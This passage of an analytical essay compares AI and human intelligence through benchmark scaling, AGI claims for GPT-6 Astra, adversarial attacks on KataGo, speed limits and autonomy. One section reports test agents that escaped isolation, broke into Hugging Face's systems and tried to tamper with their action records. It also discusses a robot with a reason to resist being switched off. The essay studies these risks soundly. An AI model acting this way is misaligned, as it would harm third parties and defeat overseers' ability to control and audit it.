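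In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson replied that we could recognise a superintelligence even without a definition. It might be to the mathematician John von Neumann what von Neumann was to an average person. Aaronson saw no reason to think that the brain was near any physical limit, because the birth canal and the body's energy supply restrict its size. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who asks why one device should play music, send letters and do difficult sums. The general-purpose computer does all three, though each task might well have seemed to need its own machine.

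Events since 2022 favour Aaronson on this point. Pinker expected progress to come from separate engineering efforts, as with self-driving cars, and thought it made no sense to ask for AlphaGo's IQ. But a single language model now writes software, proves theorems and describes photographs. This supports the idea that one machine can have a broad range of abilities, but not the idea that it can be ranked against people on a single scale.

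### What a composite score can predict

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which is better evidence for a common factor than Pinker's argument would suggest. In a 2023 study, David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for about 85% of the differences between them. That figure may be too high, because many of the models were variants of the same few originals.

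Researchers use this regularity to put many tests on one scale, a method called benchmark stitching. In the version that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, the expected score of a model on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model should score 88% when C is 2 above D and 12% when C is 2 below D. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both models' tests. Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound basis for extrapolating progress.

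A composite of this kind predicts how models will do compared with other models, but it is little help in comparing their abilities with ours, because people and models find different tests hard. In the three-skill example, all three of the machine's abilities double every year. They are perfectly correlated, so one number would predict its level in each, but its profile is never human. Machine abilities could therefore share a common factor, as its defenders claim, without machines having to pass through a human mix of abilities, as the critics argue.

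Composite scores can also hide large changes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, OpenAI reported 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

### Claims that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it qualified as AGI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Five days later, Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang, who heads the largest maker of AI chips, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed for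 general intelligence, and noted that none of these tests is generally accepted.

Astra's results vary widely. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench was among its lowest scores, but the highest of any model OpenAI compared. Many of the other proposed tests had not been tried on Astra. OpenAI had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations at about the same time, but a stronger internal model had produced that proof. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several systems have done.

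These percentages don't show how a model compares with people unless people have taken the same tests. A score of 41% would be superhuman on a test that most office workers fail, while 98% would be ordinary on a test that most adults pass.

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 have a human baseline. Players receive no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers first tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that every game could be solved. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This standard is somewhat above the typical person's performance because it excludes players who gave up.

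ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two set-ups. In the standard one, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes, and it scored 62.7%. In the other, software called an adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

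The model and the games were the same, so much of the difference must come from how the software managed the model's memory. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning without the adapter. Whether Astra is above or below the human level at these games depends on which set-up is used. Human players keep their memories from one move to the next, so the set-up with the adapter seems a fairer comparison with them. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also succeed in the standard set-up, where the model must decide for itself what to remember.

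The choice of set-up also affects how fast progress appears to be. OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that set-up. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still eightfold.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. ARC Prize's games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also denied that the result was proof of AGI. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Like the rule in the second row of the table, theirs allows a machine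 to fail at some things.

### Failing easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find simple. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family differ only in details such as names or layout. At least three of four people had solved the first question in each family, and at least one AI model had failed it.

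Each of 18 models answered every question six times. GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8% of the time. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers. Astra scored 83.4% on this measure. If its errors were scattered at random, it would have scored only about 59%, so they must be concentrated on certain questions. Yet failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle but rarely failed the other three.

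Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on visual ones.

People had roughly the opposite pattern. On the larger question set from which the exam was drawn, they answered 84% of visual questions correctly and 76% of mathematical and rule-following ones. On the final exam, the models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical and rule-following ones. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 narrower categories. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always solved those questions. Three of four people named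 a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Models made mistakes of this kind too, such as giving the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose wording had been changed.

This is the most direct evidence that models and people have different profiles, but the selection of questions exaggerates the contrast. The researchers chose questions that models had failed, then removed those that too many people failed. Even then, people answered only 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on a single try. The people did not have to get 16 answers right in a row. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with random errors, would do that about once in five attempts.

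The exam also supports the claim that abilities rise together. Calculated from its category scores, the correlation across the 18 models between reliability on mathematical questions and on visual ones is about 0.87, but all 18 were more reliable on the mathematical questions. Visual scores are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on visual families, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. Visual perception may therefore not hold general systems back for the longest, and gaps in abilities that no short quiz can measure, such as learning on the job for months, may matter more.

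Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one absurd error doesn't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, since optical illusions fool people and we don't conclude that people are stupid. They also expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds work differently from machines, but this doesn't follow from the first claim. A difference in design explains why two systems have different strengths, but it cannot guarantee that each will always be better at something.

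### A gap inside a superhuman skill

A system can be uneven within a single skill. KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, is much stronger than any professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Yet the second program was weak enough at Go in general that amateurs could beat it.

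The attacking program won mainly by letting KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A person would see the danger well before that. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: training KataGo on positions containing such rings, training it through nine rounds against newly trained attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. All three programs resisted some old attacks, but new attackers beat them in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the same trick. Such a weakness should be relatively easy to fix in Go, since the rules are simple and a program can practise against its attackers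 as often as needed.

KataGo passed the human level years ago in ordinary games against strong players, but in 2023 it still played below the level of a good amateur against an opponent who knew its worst weakness. Even for a single skill, the date when a system passes the human level can therefore depend on how it is tested. Results in ordinary games matter most to someone who wants a training partner, while results against an informed opponent matter most to someone who has to rely on a system that other people are trying to defeat.

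### How long a skill stays within the human range

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared AI to a train that might not stop or even slow down at "Humanville Station". On this picture, AI would pass through the human level but may spend little time there.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people tend to think of them as opposite ends of the scale. All healthy people have the same brain parts in much the same arrangement, and differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee. A machine that improved steadily past the chimpanzee's level might therefore seem to jump from idiot to genius almost at once.

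The argument wrongly assumes that similar designs must perform similarly. A car with a worn-out clutch may not get up a hill that another car of the same model can climb. The human range is evidently wide when we measure it by results. In chess, a beginner can be about 2,000 Elo points below a world champion, so the beginner should expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against the champion.

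The research group AI Impacts tested the idea by measuring how long machines took to cross the human range at various tasks. The last two rows of the table are more recent. The programming figures come from scores on the contest website Codeforces that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, and compare the company's models GPT-4o and o3.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Time taken |
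|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best person | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than the best person | At least 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Top professional | About 21 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Slightly below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | About 3 years |
| Programming contests | 11th percentile of contestants | 99.8th percentile | About 7 months |
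| ARC-AGI-3 games | Below 1% | Fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels | About 6 months |

The ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026 (Simon Willison). The best of the leading models scored 0.50% at launch (Research & Development World). Astra's result with the adapter came in early September. By December, Astra's successor had reached 100% with the same kind of help (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

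The rows are not strictly comparable. The chess crossing runs from beginner to champion, but the ARC-AGI-3 crossing starts below the human range and ends slightly above its middle. Nobody has established how Astra compares with the best human players. The "trained person" for ImageNet was mainly one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the pictures before testing himself. People who enter programming contests can already program, so someone at the 11th percentile among them programs better than most adults. The newest tests may also be unrepresentative, because designers tend to choose tasks that machines currently fail but may soon learn.

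Even allowing for this, the long and short crossings are both informative, because how long a crossing takes depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the human range. Suppose that going from beginner to champion takes a millionfold increase in effective computation, which combines better hardware, more hardware and more efficient programs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year. At that rate alone, the crossing would take 34 years. They estimate that effective computation has recently grown about tenfold a year, which would shorten the crossing to six years. If spending stopped growing but hardware and programs kept improving at the rates they assume, it would take about nine years.

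The decades that chess programs took to cross the human range are therefore good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that this range is narrow, at least for skills that people practise for years. They are weaker evidence that future crossings will be slow, since for most of that time chess programs relied on slow computers and hand-written rules. Yudkowsky could also reply that these programs had no general intelligence, so their history doesn't measure the distance between a dull mind and a brilliant one. The programming result is more relevant to this reply, because the models that crossed the human range there could also do many other things.

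The time also depends on whether we count the years of research or the training time of one system. Go programs took at least three decades of research to go from beginner to champion, and during that time people lived with programs that were about as good as people. Once the method existed, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in less than two days.

A machine can cross the human range quickly in each skill but take much longer to cross it in all of them. In the three-skill example, if the human range runs from half to twice the typical person's level, the machine crosses it in two years for each skill, from year 1 to 3 for A, year 4 to 6 for B and year 11 to 13 for C. It therefore takes twelve years from first entering the human range to leaving it in all three skills, and for six of those years it is not within the range in any skill.

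## What faster computation adds

A machine that reasoned no better than an average adult could still outperform people by thinking faster. Its owners could also run thousands of copies of it or improve its reasoning. Extra computing power can provide any of these gains, but they have different limits.

Suppose a mathematician needs 1,000 steps to prove a theorem, at a minute per step, or nearly 17 hours in total. A tenfold serial speed-up, which means doing the same steps faster, would cut this to 100 minutes. Ten copies of the mathematician would not finish sooner, because each step depends on the one before. But if one mathematician had a 10% chance of finding the proof, ten searching independently would have about a 65% chance of finding it. A mathematician who reasoned better might find a proof with only 50 steps, or one that the others would never find.

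Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of a guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains the book's three forms of superintelligence, which roughly match these gains. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually create the other two.

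Grace argues that a fast system can generally do whatever a comparable group can, because it can work through the parts of a task in turn and loses no time to communication. A group cannot always match a fast system, however. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

The gain from adding members to a group is less clear. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists communicate mostly through speech. But a reader of Grace's guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation,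 which machines might avoid. Others replied that the easy discoveries had been made first, which would slow machines down too.

### Running a dog's mind faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of a dog's life would pass in less than nine hours. Vinge clearly doubted that the extra speed would lead to such an insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different.

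A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a machine searches for a proof by trying every possible string of symbols from an alphabet of 30. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings by 30, so a machine a million times faster can search strings only about four symbols longer in the same time. A method for identifying promising steps would help far more. Similarly, *Humanity's First Exam* found that longer reasoning did little to correct language models' mistakes about pictures, presumably because a model that has misread a picture gains little from thinking about it for longer.

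Speed would help a mind much more if it could already learn and correct itself. In a thousand years, a person with an ordinary memory and plenty of paper could master many subjects and invent better notation for them. At a million times normal speed, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds. Vinge thought that weak superhumanity, meaning a human-like mind running faster, would be formidable.

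The computer scientist Wilks (2019) doubted that speed has much to do with intelligence. He thought that recognising patterns depends more on a large memory with good retrieval, and that enough parallel hardware can always provide speed. He was right about some tasks, such as searching a library, but not about long chains of reasoning, which cannot be divided among processors. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made the safer point that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a machine that only gets faster does not count as more intelligent.

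### How fast current models are

Writers often compare the speed of neurons with that of computer chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a typical processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, which is ten million times as often. This difference does not by itself show that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person.

Comparing neuron firing rates with processor clock speeds is misleading because one firing and one clock tick contribute very different amounts to thinking. The brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. A language model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token does about 100 billion arithmetic operations to write each one. If it writes 50 tokens a second, 40 million clock ticks pass per token. A fast neuron could fire 80 times in the time it takes a person to say one word at a normal rate.

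Output speed is a better guide. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra at 52 tokens a second and Claude Sonnet 5 at 79. Speeds vary with the date and server load, so the company has also recorded 45 for Astra. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol can write up to 750 tokens a second on specialised chips made by Cerebras, up to 14 times its standard speed. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that a smaller coding model writes more than 1,000.

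| | Tokens a second | Words a minute (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 0.9 | 40 |
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 150 |
| Person reading silently | 5.3 | 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–52 | 2,000–2,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 | 3,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | Up to 750 | Up to 34,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips | Over 1,000 | Over 45,000 |

The human figures are typical rates for English. Astra writes about 15 times as fast as people speak, and Sol on Cerebras chips about 225 times as fast. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, says the extra speed does not reduce answer quality. Speeds may rise further, since Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet are aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*).

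Language models write one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. An ordinary graphics chip spends much of this time fetching the model's numbers from separate memory. Cerebras makes a chip about the size of a dinner plate with much more memory on it, so the numbers reach the arithmetic circuits sooner. A model reads faster than it writes because it can process many tokens of existing text at once. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books in seconds, while a person needs about six hours to read a 90,000-word book.

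None of these figures measures how fast a model thinks compared with a person. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it solves a problem that a person may solve with a quick sketch. Artificial Analysis found that Astra wrote at nearly the same speed on its two highest reasoning settings, 45 and 47 tokens a second, but took 19.2 minutes per task on the highest setting and 9.4 on the one below. The extra time raised its score on a set of tests only from 55 to 57.

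A model can also finish sooner by using fewer tokens or taking fewer actions. Astra used the fewest tokens in a comparison of coding agents by Artificial Analysis (2026). In OpenAI's simulated timings of office tasks on a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, and Astra also completed more of the tasks. The time needed to finish the same work at the same quality is therefore a better measure of speed than tokens per second.

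A system that writes 15 times as fast as a person will usually surpass people in output as soon as it reasons as well as they do. Vinge expected machines to start out fast because he thought hardware would be ready before anyone worked out the software. If the software came first, developers could build a human-equivalent machine on inadequate hardware, but it would think slowly. It could then match people in quality for some time before it overtook them in speed.

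### The parts of a project that do not speed up

Faster thinking speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl used a similar argument to show that adding processors has limited value when part of a program must run in sequence. Amdahl's law is now usually written as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent on thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project runs about 9.2 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 10 days, which is only 10 times faster.

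Kevin Kelly makes the same objection to predictions of very rapid progress. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading guide, he thinks faster thinkers would soon have to wait for slower processes. How much this matters depends on the field. The shares in the table below are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Field | Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 15 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
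|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99% | 13 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| Software | 80% | 3.9 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| Laboratory biology | 30% | 1.39 times | 1.42 times | 1.43 times |

Mathematicians need little beyond thought, and a computer can check a formal proof quickly. Programmers also have to wait for tests to run and for users to report what is wrong. If a person has to read everything the model writes, reading soon becomes the slowest part. It would take about 140 people reading nonstop to keep up with one copy of Sol at full speed. Biologists have to wait for living things. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, a mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, and a study of whether a drug extends a mouse's life can take three years.

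Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but better reasoning can change what the project requires. Suppose a biology project takes 30 days of thinking and seven 10-day rounds of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project still takes 70.3 days. If better choices also reduce the experiments to two rounds, it takes 20.3 days, about a fifth of the original 100. Accurate simulations could replace more of the experiments. In laboratory work, better reasoning may therefore save much more time than faster reasoning.

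Extra copies of a system could also run experiments in parallel if they had enough laboratories. This would speed up testing a thousand candidate drugs on cells, but it would not shorten a study of what one drug does over ten years.

### A large program translated in days

Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. A person typing ten lines a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 100 working days just to copy out that many lines.

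Most of the time probably went to working out the translation, testing it and correcting mistakes, rather than writing out the program. If a line takes about ten tokens, one model writing 50 tokens a second could produce all of it in about 28 hours.

Translation is also easy to divide among many copies of a system, because each copy can work on a different part of the program. Programmers can then compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. But somebody had already solved the original problem. The designers of a new program do not yet know which parts it will need, so the two weeks do not show how quickly AI could have created Bun from scratch.

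### The speed explosion

Faster computers might also help to design their own successors. Suppose that researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the researchers are AI systems that run on those chips, each doubling also makes them think twice as fast. The next 18 months of their work then takes nine months of ordinary time, the one after that takes four and a half, and so on. The total is

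18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into three years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He uses two-year doublings, for a total of four years, and quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. Chalmers distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and says either could happen without the other. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks machines could still far exceed human speed fairly quickly.

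Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, whose model actually relied on growing numbers of researchers. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The size of the computer science community, including machines, is c, which starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on machines. In the first equation, the community grows faster when spending is higher or computing is cheaper. In the second, computing improves faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A, the constant in the second equation, at 0.173, so a community that stayed at its starting size would double x every four years.

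If R is 0.1, each year's spending would buy machines equal to a tenth of the original community at the starting price. The community then becomes infinite after about 11 years, or in less than five if R is 1. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption, because past falls had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

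Solomonoff's model assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, which requires the work to divide perfectly among them. The version Chalmers describes instead requires researchers to think twice as fast on each new generation of chips. New chips no longer provide this speed-up automatically. Clock speeds rose quickly in the 1990s but have risen only slowly since about 2005, mainly because faster clocks produce too much heat. Newer chips gain most of their power by doing more calculations at once, which helps to run more copies but does less to speed up a single chain of thought. The Cerebras chips show that a different design can still produce a large serial speed-up, but not that engineers can repeat it indefinitely.

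Both versions also assume that progress does not get harder. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, researchers whose thinking speed doubled each time would still need 18 months for the next doubling, and there would be no explosion.

Manufacturing is a more definite obstacle, because chips take just as long to make when their designers think faster. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, and a new factory takes two years or more to build. The table shows what happens if part of each 18-month cycle is a fixed delay of this kind and only the rest speeds up.

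| Fixed delay in each cycle | First three doublings (months) | Ten doublings | Shortest possible cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18, 9, 4.5 | 3 years | No minimum |
| 3 months | 18, 10.5, 6.75 | 5 years | 3 months |
| 12 months | 18, 15, 13.5 | 11 years | 12 months |
| 18 months | 18, 18, 18 | 15 years | 18 months |

Any fixed delay, however short, prevents infinitely many doublings in a finite time. With a delay of three months, speed would still eventually rise almost sixteenfold every year. With a delay of 12 months, the cycle could never become more than one and a half times as fast as it was at the start, which is what Amdahl's law gives when p is one third. Better factories might shorten the delay, but they must be built first. Software improvements avoid this particular delay because they can run on existing chips.

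### Digital advantages and physical limits

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. Two concern speed. Machines can take in and produce information faster, and they can process it faster, either by running a sequence of steps more quickly or by doing more steps in parallel. Machines can also have much larger working memories and memorise much more than people. They can move to a different computer, perhaps while running. Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and pause or restart the copies. The copies can directly share what they learn by exchanging recorded experiences or the adjustments that training makes to their parameters.

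The last two advantages make copying a machine very different from hiring more people. Once a company has trained one excellent model, it can run as many copies as it has computers for, whereas it would have to train each excellent engineer separately. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends continued for a decade, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. Developers could then run about ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. This would not make any single copy more intelligent, but a large, well-organised group might achieve much more than one copy could.

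Digital machines have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues suggest that analogue computation, in which continuous physical quantities represent numbers, might use less energy. They add that a machine may learn less from a recording of another copy's actions than from acting for itself.

They also list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence:

- **Physics.** No signal travels faster than light, which covers only 15 centimetres during one tick of a two-gigahertz clock. In a computer 150 metres long, a signal from one end to the other would take at least 1,000 ticks. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information, a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information that a finite space with finite energy can hold.
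- **Real time.** Experiments on such things as organisms and economies take as long as they take, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them.
- **Physical manipulation.** Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make.
- **Ignorance.** Measurements are incomplete and imprecise, which limits how well any system can predict or control events.
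- **Complexity.** Some solvable problems may need an impractical amount of computation, though approximate answers are often much easier to find.
- **Logic.** Some questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop, have no general method of solution.

Genewein and colleagues caution that these limits rarely show whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. The limits on real time and manipulation matter most for the near future because they already slow projects. The physical limits on computation are much further away, since today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum.

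Their own standard for superintelligence combines quality with speed. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Across virtually all areas of human activity, a superintelligence should reliably do better than this group, and perhaps finish at least ten times sooner. A system that only reproduced the group's work in one year would meet the speed requirement but not the quality requirement.

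By Amdahl's law, even a machine that thought infinitely fast could finish such a project in a tenth of the time only if thinking had taken up at least nine-tenths of the original time. If the experts spent three of their ten years waiting for experiments, the machine would have to find a way to get by with less than one year of waiting.

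## Autonomy and self-improvement

A machine needs direction about what to think about, however fast it thinks. People now provide most of that direction by choosing the research questions, designing the training and defining the scores. A machine that took over this work might improve without waiting for people, and it might also become less human-like.

### Three kinds of autonomy

A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the sense that it carries out a task without help. But it doesn't choose what to learn, and its maker gave it the goal of cleaning floors. Carrying out tasks, choosing what to learn and forming goals are easy to confuse because people do all three.

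Machines have advanced furthest in carrying out tasks. The research group METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This figure rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). But employers generally expect workers to succeed more than half the time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its staff.

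A system chooses what to learn if it selects or invents its own practice. Self-play is a limited form of this, because the system faces a harder opponent each time it improves. The language model described earlier, which wrote difficult instructions for itself, went a little further. In both cases, people still decided what counted as success.

Whether machines can form goals depends on the kind of goal. An instrumental goal is a step towards something else, while a final goal is pursued for its own sake. A coding agent fixing a program may set itself the instrumental goal of reproducing the bug. It is much less clear whether a machine could acquire final goals that nobody intended it to have.

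### Dolgikh's argument that minds will diverge

Serge Dolgikh argues in *The trap of presumed equivalence* (2025) that machines could acquire such goals, and that human intelligence is therefore a poor yardstick for AGI. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of the paper, presents the argument in roughly four steps:

1. General intelligence means succeeding at a wide range of unfamiliar problems. No training can prepare a system for all of them, so it must explore freely and adapt how it thinks.
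2. A system that keeps reorganising its own thinking may come to form its own goals and values.
3. Machines can change in hours or seconds, while human minds change much more slowly.
4. Small differences between machines and people will therefore grow, until the two have different abilities, values and purposes. Dolgikh calls this the AGI evolutionary gap.

The first step is plausible, but a system may need less freedom than Dolgikh supposes. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games without changing its parameters. It explored each game and adapted using only its memory of what had happened so far. But learning a profession over several years probably requires lasting changes, which most current models cannot make once their training ends.

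The argument depends most on the second step, from adaptive learning to independent goals. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to any general rule that one leads to the other, because it shows that a system can revise all its methods and keep its goal. It discarded one strategy after another and developed ideas about Go that no person had taught it, but it only ever tried to win, because every change to its network served that goal.

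Learning can nevertheless produce a goal that the designers did not intend. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward during training, so nothing had favoured the goal the researchers intended.

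This agent was very simple and had no freedom to choose what it learned, so unintended goals can arise without the autonomy Dolgikh describes. AlphaGo Zero had some of that autonomy but did not acquire a new goal. The risk of unintended goals depends on whether training distinguishes the intended goal from others that would earn the same reward. Free exploration might make these goals harder to distinguish, because a system that explores widely will meet more situations that its designers never tested.

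Dolgikh also says that no feasible procedure can guarantee that such a system's values will stay consistent with ours. That may be true, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that divergence is likely, since nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall either.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a related objection in *Scientific American* in 2019, arguing that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. In their view, people have such a drive because our ancestors were social primates who competed for mates and status. Machines have no such history, so they would want power only if somebody built them to.

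The usual reply is that a machine can have a reason to seek power without any such drive. In an online debate with LeCun the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct. Money, information and computing power are similarly useful for almost any goal. LeCun answered that competent designers would add safeguards to the robot's objective.

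An incident in 2026 shows that adding safeguards is harder than it sounds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran tests of hacking skills on roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI had not asked for any of this, but the agents could have done it all as a means of doing well on the tests, without having a new final goal.

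LeCun and Zador are therefore probably right that a desire for power does not come with intelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because the coffee robot resists being switched off even without such a desire. The example does little to support Dolgikh's argument, though, because the robot's values have not drifted. Its only goal is still to do what its owner asked.

The last two steps of Dolgikh's argument also need an extra assumption, because fast changes need not all go in one direction. If a system's values shifted by one unit a day in the same direction, they would be 365 units from the start after a year, but typically only about 19 units away if each shift were in a random direction. Developers can also correct a system, or train its successor from scratch on human writing and ratings. Minds will drift far apart only if the changes last, build on each other and go uncorrected.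 That could happen if machines took over the design of their successors.

### From one better machine to many

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" begins with a machine that surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so this machine could design better ones than people can. If each successor can do the same, human intelligence is soon far behind.

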